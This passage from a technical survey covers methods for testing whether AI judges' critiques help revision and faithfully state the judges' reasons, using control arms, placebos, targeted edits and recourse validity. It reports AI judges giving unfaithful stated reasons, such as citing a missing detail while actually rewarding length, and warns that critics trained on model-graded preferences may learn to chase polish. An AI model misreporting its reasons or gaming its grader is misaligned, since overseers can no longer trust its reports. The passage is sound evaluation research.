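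## Separating the critique's content from the effects of trying again

A reviser that improves a draft after reading a critique might have improved it anyway. Even without feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had planted.

To measure what a critique adds, the tester has the same reviser work on the same drafts under other conditions, called control arms. Each arm keeps part of what the critique provides and leaves out the rest.

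### What each control arm removes

| Control arm | What the reviser sees | What remains after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct revision | The draft and a request to improve it | Everything the critique adds |
| Placebo critique | The draft and a text that looks like a critique but has no information about the draft | The critique's content |
| Critique of a different draft | The draft and a real critique of another draft | The match between critique and draft |
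| Another model's critique | The draft and another model's critique of it | Anything only the judge could contribute |
| Fresh samples | The task alone, with several attempts for the same total cost | The advantage of critique and revision over starting again |

Direct revision, in which the model revises its draft without a critique, controls for the extra computation and the luck of a second attempt. If the critique implies that the draft is faulty, the direct-revision prompt should too, because that information alone can help, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found with Qwen3 8B.

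A placebo critique should match the real one in length, layout and tone, and it is easy to get wrong. "The summary has a shortcoming that a careful reader would notice" is a reasonable placebo for the trial summary. "The summary should include all the important figures" sounds just as generic, but it could direct the reviser to the sample size. One check is to ask a reader to match placebos to drafts. The reader should do no better than chance, but advice that helps every draft equally would still pass.

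Critiques written for other drafts are easier to make, since the tester only has to shuffle the real ones so that none stays with its own draft. They have the vocabulary and detail of real critiques. But a criticism such as "The summary omits the dose" may be true of many summaries, so a shuffled critique can still be useful. If the criticism is false of its new draft, the reviser may damage the draft by acting on it. The difference between matched and shuffled critiques therefore combines the benefit of true criticism with the harm of false criticism. A placebo avoids most of that harm, so it is worth running both controls.

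The other model should have similar ability and receive the same prompt and length limit. Otherwise, a gap between the two critics may only reflect a difference in their knowledge of medical trials. In the prediction tests by Mayne and colleagues, substitute explanations from such models provided most of the benefit of a model's own explanations.

### The arithmetic of an 18-point gain

Suppose a tester collects drafts of which 40 percent pass the outcome measure, then revises all of them in four ways:

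| Text | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Original drafts | 40% |
| Direct revision | 52% |
| Revision with a placebo critique | 53% |
| Revision with the judge's own critique | 58% |
| Revision with another model's critique | 58% |

The judge's critiques appear to have raised the pass rate by 18 points. The control arms divide that gain as follows:

retrying = 52 − 40 = 12 points

form of a critique = 53 − 52 = 1 point

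content of the critique = 58 − 53 = 5 points

specific to the judge's own critique = 58 − 58 = 0 points

Two-thirds of the gain came from trying again. The content of the critiques added 5 points, and using another model's critiques instead added just as much.

The first three parts add up to 18 because each subtraction starts where the previous one ended. They would add up to the overall difference whatever the pass rates were, so the sum isn't evidence that the parts work independently. For example, a numbered list might help a reviser follow true advice but do nothing for empty advice. The 5 points credited to content would then include some help from the form.

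The judge's critiques and the other model's critiques can also produce equal pass rates by helping different drafts. Before concluding that the critiques are interchangeable, the tester should count how many drafts passed with only one of the two.

### How many drafts it takes

Five points is a small difference to detect. Suppose the tester gives each arm its own set of drafts and wants 80 percent power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, the number of drafts needed in each arm is about

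n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. For 53 and 58 percent, this gives about 1,550 drafts per arm. The 12-point effect of retrying needs only about 270, and the 1-point effect of form would need about 39,000. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that revision helps but much too small to show whether the critique had anything to do with it.

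Pairing reduces the number. The tester revises every draft once with the placebo and once with the real critique, then looks only at the drafts where the two results differ. If q is the share of drafts that differ and d is the difference in pass rates, the number of drafts needed is about

n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²))² / d²

Suppose 10 percent of drafts pass only with the real critique and 5 percent only with the placebo. Then q is 0.15, d is 0.05, and about 470 drafts are enough. If the results differ between arms for 25 percent of drafts and d is still 0.05, the tester needs about 780. Pairing helps because many drafts are so easy or so hard that they get the same result in both arms, and it removes the noise they would otherwise add. If the two results for a draft were unrelated, they would differ for about half the drafts, and the tester would again need about 1,550, though each draft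 would be used in both arms.

Showing that the two models' critiques work equally well also takes a large sample. With 1,550 unpaired drafts per arm and both pass rates at 58 percent, the 95 percent interval for the difference would still extend about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the judge's own critiques could be slightly better or worse than the other model's. To claim equivalence, the tester has to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

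### Fresh samples at equal cost

A critique loop generates a draft, a critique and a revision. For roughly the same cost, a model could write three drafts. If each had an independent 40 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be

1 − 0.6³ = 78 percent

which is well above the 58 percent that the critiques achieved. But a model's attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If half the tasks had a pass rate of 70 percent and the other half 10 percent, the average would still be 40 percent, but the chance of at least one pass in three would fall to 62 percent.

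The tester also needs a way to pick the good draft. A set of tests can do this for a program, but most summaries have no equivalent, and choosing at random among the three drafts would leave the pass rate at 40 percent. If the model chooses by its own judgement, the pass rate usually falls between those for random choice and a set of tests. The tester should use the same selection method in every arm and count all the text the model reads and writes, because a prompt that includes a draft and a critique takes more computation than the task alone.

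This arm shows whether a critique is worth its cost. A critique may be true and useful even if spending the same money elsewhere would have brought more improvement. The arm can't isolate the effect of the critique's content, because the reviser in the critique arm sees a draft as well as the critique.

Saunders and colleagues made this comparison with their summarising models, trained to revise both with and without a critique. They sampled several critiques and used the one the model rated most likely to be valid and helpful. For direct revision, they sampled up to eight revisions and kept the one the model rated least likely to be flawed. They also had the model write eight new summaries from scratch and chose among them in the same way (best-of-8). The model could keep its original summary if it rated the revision worse.

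Revising with a critique and revising directly both clearly improved on the original summaries for large models, but did little or nothing for small ones. Small models were especially bad at revising with critiques when they could not keep the original. For large models, revising with a critique seemed to beat a single direct revision only if the critique was the best of several. The result was then about as good as the best of eight fresh summaries, which took roughly the same compute. Choosing the best of eight direct revisions seemed to be a stronger baseline and may have beaten revising with critiques.

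The results were noisy, and Saunders and colleagues concluded only that critiques may not be competitive when computation is equal. They had no placebo arm, so the advantage of a selected critique over one direct revision may come partly from the extra reading and rating used to select it.

### A model's own feedback over ten attempts

In the largest recent comparison, *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, on four kinds of problem. Each model had up to ten attempts at a problem. After a wrong answer, it either received feedback or was only told to revise its solution. Every model wrote feedback for itself and for every other model, with instructions to identify the most important mistake without giving away the answer.

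The table shows the average share of problems solved within ten attempts. The last column uses whichever critic worked best for each reviser.

| Problems | Unguided revision | Own feedback | Best critic's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Language puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

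According to the paper's text, self-feedback changed final accuracy by between −1.2 and +8.7 points compared with unguided revision, while the best critic added 9.2 to 16.6 points. The table gives lower limits of +0.6 and +9.6 instead. Either way, most of the improvement seen with self-feedback would have happened without it. On the mathematics problems, for example, accuracy rose 20.7 points over the first attempt with unguided revision and 24.7 points with self-feedback.

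Even the 8.7 points on grid puzzles overstate the effect of self-feedback, because about 3 of them were already there at the first attempt, before any model had received feedback. At that stage, Gemma 4 31B had solved 10.5 percent of the puzzles in the unguided run and 53.3 percent in the self-feedback run. A tester can avoid this problem by starting every run from the same stored first attempts.

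The feedback on programs and grid puzzles also drew on outside information. For programs, the critic received the number of failed tests and details of the first failure. For grids, it received the differences between the answer and the correct one. The results on mathematics (4.7 points) and language puzzles (0.6 points) are a better guide to what a model can contribute by itself, because the critic had no such help on those tasks.

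The averages combine models with very different results. On the mathematics problems, self-feedback raised Qwen3.5 9B from 34.4 to 62.9 percent but lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 67.8 to 61.5 percent. Six of the 13 models did better with their own feedback, six did worse and one did the same. The large gains suggest that some models' self-feedback has real content, but they could also come from the extra reasoning a model does while writing feedback. A placebo arm would have helped to separate these explanations.

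Cupiał and colleagues used an answer key to stop each run at the first right answer, which inflates the gains because a model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. This applies to both unguided revision and self-feedback, so the comparison between them is still fair. Cupiał and colleagues also chose the best critic for each reviser after seeing the results, which further inflates the gains in the best-critic column by favouring critics that were lucky.

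### Placebos in program repair

Placebo critiques are rare in this research. Two studies of small code models used something similar, but their feedback was errors found by running programs rather than criticism written by a model. Such errors are more reliable than most critiques, so one might expect their content to have a clear effect.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 model-task pairs. In each pair, the model had failed the programming task in all eight earlier attempts. It then made four new attempts under each of five conditions. A task counted as solved if at least one program passed both the public tests and a set of hidden ones.

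| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh samples) | 26 |
| Its failed program and the tests it failed | 26 |
| The failed tests only | 15 |
| Its failed program and a placebo | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

The placebo was a list of general programming requirements with as many items as the real list of failed tests. The program, the layout and the instruction to write a corrected solution stayed the same.

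How much the error information helped depends on the comparison. Adding it to the failed program solved 18 more tasks than the program alone and 15 more than the program with a placebo, but no more than drawing fresh samples. The comparison with the placebo is the best evidence that content mattered. Of the 29 tasks solved with only one of the two, 22 were solved with the real errors and seven with the placebo. If content made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 22 or more favouring the real errors would be about 0.4 percent.

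Seeing the failed program seems to have been the problem. In a follow-up arm, İşcan told the models that they had failed and should write a different solution, but didn't show them the failed program. They solved 23 tasks, close to the 26 from fresh samples and far above the eight they solved when they saw the program. Models that saw the program may have stuck too closely to their earlier mistake, or the longer prompt may have made the task harder. In either case, direct revision can do worse than starting again, and a critique can then look useful merely by repairing the damage.

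Each method solved 26 tasks, but only six were common to both, so the tie does not show that the methods are equivalent. İşcan acknowledges not running an equivalence test. The advantage of real errors over the placebo was unstable. It reversed in a separate sample of 60, where one task favoured real errors and three favoured the placebo. In a later test on 69 tasks where the failed programs were already partly right, real errors led by one task.

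*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) then tested a system that learned from the models' errors and used them to write repair prompts. It used 40 tasks that were hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, again with four attempts per condition. The model solved 12 tasks with a placebo, 10 with real error content, 8 with errors taken from another task, and 7 with a version of the system that did not update itself during the run. Training on errors gave a similar result. A model trained on real pairs of tasks and errors solved 8 tasks, one trained on shuffled pairs solved 10, and the untrained model solved 8.

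The study was too small to establish the apparent reversal of the earlier finding. An advantage of 15 tasks in 290 corresponds to about two in 40. Only a handful of the 40 tasks came out differently between any two conditions, so chance could easily turn a lead of two into a deficit of two. İşcan designed the study to detect a lead over the placebo of at least five tasks, or 12.5 percentage points, so the result counts against a large benefit from content. It doesn't show that content and placebo are equivalent, which İşcan again did not test.

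The outcome measure was also weaker, because a program had to pass only the public tests. In the earlier study, fresh samples passed the public tests on 42 tasks but also passed the hidden tests on only 26 of them.

In a pilot for the later study, the placebo prompt left out the programming task itself. Real error content would easily have outperformed it for reasons unrelated to the errors. İşcan found the fault and corrected the placebo before the main run.

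### The dispute over unaided self-correction

Early work on critique and revision was optimistic, and some of it included revision without a critique as a control. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, trained open models on 1,000 responses that people had criticised and rewritten. Human judges preferred revisions written after a critique to revisions written without one in 54.0 percent of comparisons, and GPT-4 did in 56.9 percent. Drafting and revising made a larger difference, since even revisions written without a critique beat direct answers in 58.5 percent of human comparisons and 68.8 percent of GPT-4's. With at most 486 prompts, the 54.0 percent figure has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the critique's share of the benefit could be close to nothing.

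Researchers soon began to question whether a model can correct itself without outside help, which they call intrinsic self-correction. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues review this dispute in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*. Huang and colleagues found that prompting models to correct themselves did not improve their answers to reasoning and knowledge questions and sometimes made them worse. Stechly and colleagues reported similar failures when models tried to colour the points of a graph so that no connected points matched. Olausson and colleagues studied program repair. According to İşcan, they found that extra independent samples generally did better than repair once they counted the compute repair used, although feedback from human experts did help.

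Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown a model improving its answers to general tasks from its own prompted feedback under fair conditions. They attributed many positive results to two faults in the experiments. In some, the system used an answer key to choose which answers to revise, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. In others, the first answers came from a poor prompt. The Self-Refine study, for example, sometimes used faulty instructions or examples for the first answer and proper ones for the correction. A direct revision arm with the proper instructions would expose this second fault, because it too would improve the answers.

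Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction worked when a reliable outside source, such as a program that runs code, provided the feedback, and when developers had trained the model on a large number of corrections. It also worked on some tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Saunders and colleagues had started from the idea that recognising errors is generally easier than avoiding them, but Kamoi and colleagues think this is true only of such tasks.

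Later results mostly agree on the average effect. Self-critique made most of the models that Tang and colleagues tested less accurate, and Cupiał and colleagues found that self-feedback added little to unguided revision on problems where the critic had no outside information. The main difference is that some recent models seem to benefit a good deal from their own feedback, as Qwen3.5 9B did in mathematics. An answer key determined when those models stopped, which Kamoi and colleagues would count as unrealistic, but the same was true of the models that revised without feedback. Cupiał and colleagues tested only open models, so the strongest current models could behave differently.

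The two papers also seem to disagree about what limits improvement. Kamoi and colleagues blame the feedback, since models can usually revise well when the feedback is reliable. Cupiał and colleagues found that the choice of reviser accounted for at least 80 percent of the variation in gains across pairs of models, and the choice of critic for at most 13 percent. The reviser's share was so large partly because their revisers ranged from very weak to strong. For a given reviser, switching from the worst critic to the best still raised final accuracy by an average of 9 to 16 points, depending on the kind of problem.

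The critic's knowledge can matter even more. When Cupiał and colleagues gave critics from the Gemma 4 family the answers to the language puzzles, the share of puzzles that the revisers solved rose from 19.5 to 46.3 percent. The critics had instructions not to reveal the answers, and in a check with one reviser, at most 5 percent of their messages did. The revisers were therefore able to use good feedback, but their critics could seldom provide it without the answers.

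## What an improvement shows about the judge's real reasons

If the control arms show that a critique's content improved the revision, and not merely the second attempt, then the critique contained useful information about the draft. It may still misstate why the judge gave the draft its score, because a true remark can help the reviser even if it had no effect on the score.

### Four kinds of critique

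A critique can be faithful or unfaithful, and useful or not, in any combination.

| | Useful to a reviser | Not useful to a reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The judge marks a summary down for a wrong dose, and says so | The judge marks an answer down because a label dates it to 1950, and says so |
| Unfaithful | The judge marks a summary down for being short, but blames a missing sample size | The judge marks a summary down for being short, but blames a dose that is in fact correct |

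In practice, some critiques seem to be useful but unfaithful and others faithful but not useful, so a better revision is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it would be if the two properties always occurred together.

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, describe criticisms that were useful but barely affected the score. They changed five numbers in the text of each of 60 recent research papers so that the numbers contradicted the rest of the paper. Three Claude models then reviewed the papers and scored them from 0 to 100. More than 90% of the reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the five errors lowered the average score by less than 3.5 points. For two of the three models, this drop was smaller than the usual difference in score between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

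Correcting the numbers barely changed the average score either. In a second experiment, AI writers revised 24 drafts that each contained up to six planted errors. Without any check on the numbers, about three errors per paper remained, and a new reviewer gave the papers an average of 27.0. With automatic checks that left no errors, the averages were between 26.9 and 27.5. A review that gave the wrong numbers as its main reason for a low score would therefore have been largely unfaithful, even though pointing them out is useful to the paper's readers. The evidence is imperfect because a reviewer can repeat a wrong number without noticing the error, and reviews list several weaknesses without showing how much each one affected the score.

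A faithful critique can be useless if the judge's real reason was a bad one. When Marioriyad and colleagues swapped the date labels on factual answers, Qwen3 235B's choices shifted by 32 percentage points, and 57 percent of its critiques mentioned the date. Where the label decided the choice, a critique that gave the date as a reason was faithful. But a reviser who acted on that critique could only change the date, which might reverse the verdict without improving the answer.

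The judge's reason can also be a good one that is hard to address by revising. In *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an AI system revised rejected research papers in response to reviews. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in the experiments and their execution, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying ideas. If a reviewer rejects a paper because its idea isn't new, and says so, the critique is faithful even though a reviser can do very little with it.

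### Why the original judge has to score the text again

An external outcome measure, such as a set of tests or a clinician's checklist, can show that the critique, C, is useful, but not that it explains the judge's verdict, V. The reviser produces the revision, R, from C and the draft, D, and the measure then scores R. Neither step uses V. If a clinician, rather than the judge, had written the same sentence about the sample size, the reviser would have had the same information and the revision would have been just as good.

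To learn about the judge's reasons, the tester needs new scores from the same judge, with the same rubric and answer format. Scoring an ordinary revision isn't enough, because a reviser usually changes several things at once. In the running example, suppose the judge scores four versions of the summary 50 times each, with these average results:

| Version of the summary | Average score |
|---|---|
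| Original | 2.1 |
| Sample size added, same length | 2.2 |
| Lengthened, sample size still missing | 3.4 |
| Ordinary revision: longer, with the sample size | 3.5 |

The ordinary revision gained 1.4 points. Fixing the flaw that the critique named gained 0.1, which could easily be chance with 50 runs of each version, while lengthening the summary gained 1.3. The judge's score depended almost entirely on length, so the critique is unfaithful.

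The revision loop would still appear to succeed by either measure. The clinician prefers the revision because it includes the sample size, and the judge prefers it because it is longer. The two measures agree for unrelated reasons, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would normally be.

Real judges differ in how much they reward length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with versions expanded mostly with filler, and three judges tended to prefer the expanded versions. These judges also chose a complete answer over a truncated one in 88 to 100 percent of cases, so quality probably affected their choices too. But *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 21 judges that found almost no bias towards length. A tester should therefore measure the length bias of the judge being tested instead of assuming it.

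### Designing a targeted edit

Nobody seems to have published this exact test for written critiques of drafts. The following design is an inference from studies of other kinds of explanation:

1. Score the original draft many times, each time in a new conversation.
2. Repair only the flaw that the critique cites, keeping the length and everything else as close to the original as possible.
3. Make a control edit of the same size in the same place, leaving the flaw unrepaired.
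4. Make another version that changes the suspected real cause and leaves the cited flaw alone.
5. Have the same judge score every version with the original prompt, without seeing the earlier score, the critique or any sign that the text is a revision.

In the running example, the repair could change "a large group of patients" to "a group of 212 patients", which has the same number of words. The control edit could instead change "patients" to "volunteers" in the original phrase.

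The closest published protocol tests choices between candidates. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had open models read short profiles, choose one candidate to answer a question, and name something missing from the profile of a candidate they had rejected. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B's stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010 and asked again in a new prompt, the model switched to that film. It kept its original choice when the added sentence was irrelevant, and when either sentence was added to the profile of a film it hadn't mentioned.

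Rastogi had adapted the sentence about the director from another film's profile, so it was false. That doesn't matter for the test, because the model's complaint was only that the profile lacked the information.

In the first set of about 380 cases, 25 choices switched to the edited candidate only when the missing fact was added, and 7 only when the irrelevant sentence was added. This suggests the stated reasons had some influence. The effect was not clear in a second set with other models, where the counts were 10 and 6. The two kinds of sentence also differed in fluency, and the effect weakened when Rastogi compared only the most closely matched pairs. Most stated reasons were not enough to change the outcome. On questions about dates, adding the missing fact switched only about one choice in ten.

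Rastogi's clearest result shows why the control edit has to be in the same place as the repair. With six candidates, 36 choices changed only when the irrelevant sentence was in the rejected candidate's profile, and 9 changed only when it was in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. Editing the text a model has criticised can therefore change its decision even if the edit is irrelevant.

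The new conversation matters because earlier scores influence later ones. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. When the prompt presented each text as a revision and gave a randomly chosen failing score for an earlier attempt, seven of the eight models scored the same texts lower on average, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A warning to disregard this information didn't reduce the shift for the one model and task on which it was tested, although a warning did improve accuracy in a separate experiment with labelled industry data. If the judge in the running example could still see its earlier score of 2, the new score might stay low after a repair that would otherwise have raised it, and a faithful critique would look unfaithful.

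The edit also has to address the critique's reason, because a critique can identify the right passage for the wrong reason. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), two models checked whether answers relied on a clause that a newer version of a document had replaced. They caught 62 and 76 percent of the faults if any complaint counted, but only 33 and 24 percent if the complaint had to say that the clause was no longer in force, although nearly all the complaints named the right clause. The scoring was rough, since a human check agreed with it on only 35 of 50 replies. A tester who simply replaced the clause would fix the fault and might credit a model that had misunderstood the fault.

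An unchanged score is weak evidence if the judge missed the edit. Chen and colleagues tested how seven judges responded to small edits when deciding whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. The judges kept 94.5 percent of their verdicts after harmless edits, but changed only 31.9 percent after edits that should have made a difference. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model judged 493 pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it, and gave opposite verdicts in only 37.7 percent of the pairs.

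One remedy is to ask the judge for a new critique of the repaired summary. If the new critique still lists the sample size as missing, the judge probably didn't detect the edit, and the test is inconclusive. If the critique no longer lists the sample size as missing but the score is still 2, the omission probably wasn't what kept the score down.

Many stated reasons will have some influence on the judgement, but less than another factor. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) examined 314 choices where the factor a model named as most important differed from the one inferred from its behaviour. Removing the named factor changed 36.0 percent of the choices, and removing the other changed 59.2 percent. The tester should therefore compare the sizes of the effects, as in the table of scores above, rather than only check whether the score changed.

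### True reasons whose repair changes nothing

A critique can also name a real reason and still fail the targeted-edit test if a second reason is enough to keep the verdict the same. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this problem in decisions that follow written rules, where a program can work out every reason for a denial.

In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets are over the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a home that it could live in. Under Department of Housing and Urban Development rules, either fact alone disqualifies the family. Gemma 4 12B explained the denial by saying that the family's assets were too high, which was true, and it cited the right regulation. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the agency would still reject it because of the home.

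Arunkumar calls the missing quality "recourse validity". An explanation has this quality if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. For example, a student who wants one kind of grant doesn't get recourse by applying for another.

Here, a reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the denial whatever the other facts are, with the person's request held fixed. The family's denial has two reasons, {assets} and {home}, each a single fact. An explanation has recourse validity if and only if it cites at least one fact from every reason. The cited facts then form what mathematicians call a hitting set, which is a set that overlaps every set in a collection.

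The proof has two halves. First, suppose the explanation cites nothing from one of the reasons. Changing the cited facts then leaves that reason intact, and it still guarantees the denial, so there is no recourse. Second, suppose no change to the cited facts would reverse the decision. The uncited facts must then guarantee the denial by themselves, so they contain a reason from which the explanation cites nothing. Therefore, if the explanation cites something from every reason, some change to the cited facts must reverse the decision.

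So a single true reason gives recourse only if it shares a fact with every other reason. Arunkumar tested this on seven rule systems, covering access to software and documents, food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of them, at least 95 percent of the denials with two or more reasons had no single reason that gave recourse. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so any one of them gave recourse.

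Arunkumar then scored 141,750 explanations from 20 language models to test whether citing a true reason predicted recourse. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen explanation with recourse ranks above a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect predictor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For the 11 smallest models, citing a true reason scored 0.93 when the denial had one reason and 0.49 when it had several. With several reasons, then, an explanation's correctness was no better than guessing at predicting whether acting on it would work.

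Three models also graded a sample of the explanations. The table shows how well their answers to two questions identified explanations that gave recourse, again as AUROC.

| Grader | Are the stated reasons true? | Would changing exactly these facts work? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The graders rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for truth. Two of the graders could still identify the failures when asked about the outcome. The third was much less reliable, and it took an exact calculation from the rules to show which graders to trust.

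Stronger models gave recourse more often. On denials with several reasons, the rates were 92 to 99 percent for the five leading commercial models and 23 to 70 percent for the 11 small ones. With four or more reasons, even the commercial models averaged 84 percent. Asking for every rule that caused the denial raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 models with the most room to improve. In a test with three small models, asking what the person should change made almost no difference.

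Recourse validity is a lenient standard because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would lead to approval, even if the explanation doesn't say which change. Between 25 and 34 percent of the three small models' explanations had recourse validity, but 17 to 21 percent led to approval when Arunkumar applied the changes the models proposed. An explanation that cites every fact the person could change will also pass whenever recourse is possible, even if it explains little.

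### Telling an unfaithful critique from an incomplete one

In Arunkumar's study, rule systems made the decisions and the language models only explained them. A judge reaches its own verdict on a summary, and nobody has a list of its reasons. But a judge could behave similarly to those rule systems, like the one described earlier that gives a low score for either shortness or a missing sample size. The table compares that judge with the one in the running example.

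| Version of the summary | Judge that penalises only shortness | Judge that penalises either fault |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Sample size added, same length | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Lengthened, sample size still missing | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Both | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Both judges write "The summary omits the sample size." This critique is unfaithful for the first judge and true but incomplete for the second, which also objected to the length. The targeted edit gives the same result for both judges, as does an ordinary revision. Their results differ only for the longer summary without the sample size. A tester who stopped after the targeted edit would wrongly conclude that the second judge's critique was unfaithful too.

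The tester can also start from the fully repaired summary and put the cited flaw back. Removing the sample size from the last version in the table, while keeping the length constant, lowers the first judge's score from 3.5 to 3.4 and the second's from 3.5 to 2.2. The omission alone is therefore enough to produce a low score from the second judge. This approach is also practical when there are many suspected faults, because putting five faults back one at a time takes only five new versions, while testing every combination would take 32.

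Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested both necessity and sufficiency on models' own decisions. In one task, models rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5 and named the three features that had influenced the rating most. The researchers then deleted the passage behind one feature and had the model rate the prompt again in three separate calls. If the rating changed, the feature was necessary for the original rating. They also tried keeping that passage and deleting all the other risky ones. If the rating stayed the same, the feature was sufficient. When two passages would each earn a 5 alone, both are sufficient but neither is necessary, so a researcher who tested only for necessity would wrongly conclude that neither influenced the rating.

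Features that models named earlier tended to matter more, but the relationship was only moderate. On the risk ratings, the average correlation between the stated order and the measured influence was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. In 25.8 percent of responses, a feature the model hadn't named was more necessary than the weakest one it had named, and in 8.9 percent, an unnamed feature was more sufficient. When the task was to match clients with financial advisers, both rates were about 58 percent.

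Those two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. The client profiles had 18 features, so with only three calls per feature, one of the 15 unnamed features could come out ahead by chance. The prompts contained only three or four risky passages, which left little for the models to omit. Four of the eight models were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort, so the results cover only five distinct systems. The models also chose from a fixed list of feature names, which is much easier to test than a critique in ordinary prose.

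### Judging critiques by whether people can act on them

A judge's reasons are very hard to establish, but critiques can also be assessed by what people can do with them. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models' explanations of their own decisions can be highly actionable even when their faithfulness is in doubt, and that researchers should test whether these explanations help people make better decisions. They call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it".

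Some of Herrewijnen and colleagues' objections to existing tests also apply to targeted edits. Models give different answers from one run to the next, but repeated scoring deals with this. Small changes in wording can also affect the answer, and control edits deal with much of that problem. Finally, a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. They accept that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness, because a model that credits a passage it ignored has misdescribed its decision. However, Arunkumar's cases suggest that the verdict may stay the same after an edit even when the model did take account of the passage, because another reason was enough.

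Arunkumar's results also support the emphasis on action, since asking whether advice would work exposed failures that asking about truth had missed. But whether a critique is actionable depends on the person's goal. The complaint about the sample size helps a writer who wants a better summary. It doesn't help an engineer who wants to correct the judge, or a writer who needs a higher score from this judge, because it is unfaithful. Acting on it raises the score by only 0.1 points.

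Herrewijnen and colleagues argue a position and report no experiments. They suggest comparing people's decisions with and without explanations on accuracy, time and how often people wrongly override the model. If such a study recruited only writers who wanted better summaries, the critique in the running example would do well, and nobody would discover that the judge rewards padding.

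## Training models to write critiques that pass these tests

A developer who can score critiques can also train a model to write higher-scoring ones. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which each output the model writes receives a numerical reward and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Researchers have rewarded critiques for leading to a successful revision, reaching the right verdict, resembling a human critique and helping a predictor. Only the last reward depends on how the critique relates to the judge's own behaviour, so the others can improve critiques without making them more faithful.

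### Revision success as a reward

The loop of critique and revision becomes a training method when the critic, the model that writes the critiques, is rewarded according to the score of the revised draft. A reviser that stays fixed during training rewrites the draft using the critique, and the result is scored with tests or an answer key. *RL4F* (2023) describes an early version with GPT-3 as the reviser.

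Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to programming in a system called CTRL. The critic and the reviser both started as Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The critic first learned to imitate critiques that the model had written with the help of test results, and then went through reinforcement learning. It wrote several critiques of each program, the reviser followed each one, and every critique received

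A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R within the group. If two of eight revisions pass, the critiques behind them get 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, training learns nothing from that program.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, after one revision. The last two columns are shares of all the problems.

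| Critic | Programs that pass | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder before training | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After imitation only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| After reinforcement learning (CTRL) | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The trained critic's advice fixed 5 percent of the wrong programs, compared with 2.5 percent for the untrained critic's, and broke 11 percent of the right ones, compared with 23 percent. Every row used the same reviser, so a second attempt can't explain the gain of 3.4 points over the untrained critic. The trained critic also did as well as an untrained critic that could see the test results.

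The gains were smaller or absent elsewhere. On easier problems, the pass rate rose from 77.83 to 78.84 percent. With GPT-4o as the reviser, the trained critic helped on CodeContests but did worse than the untrained critic on another benchmark, LiveCodeBench.

Summaries don't come with tests that a revision can pass or fail. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes a reward that could work for them, based on whether the revised response is preferable to the first one. But if a model judges which response is better, the critic may learn to ask for polish, because model graders often prefer a polished text to a corrected one.

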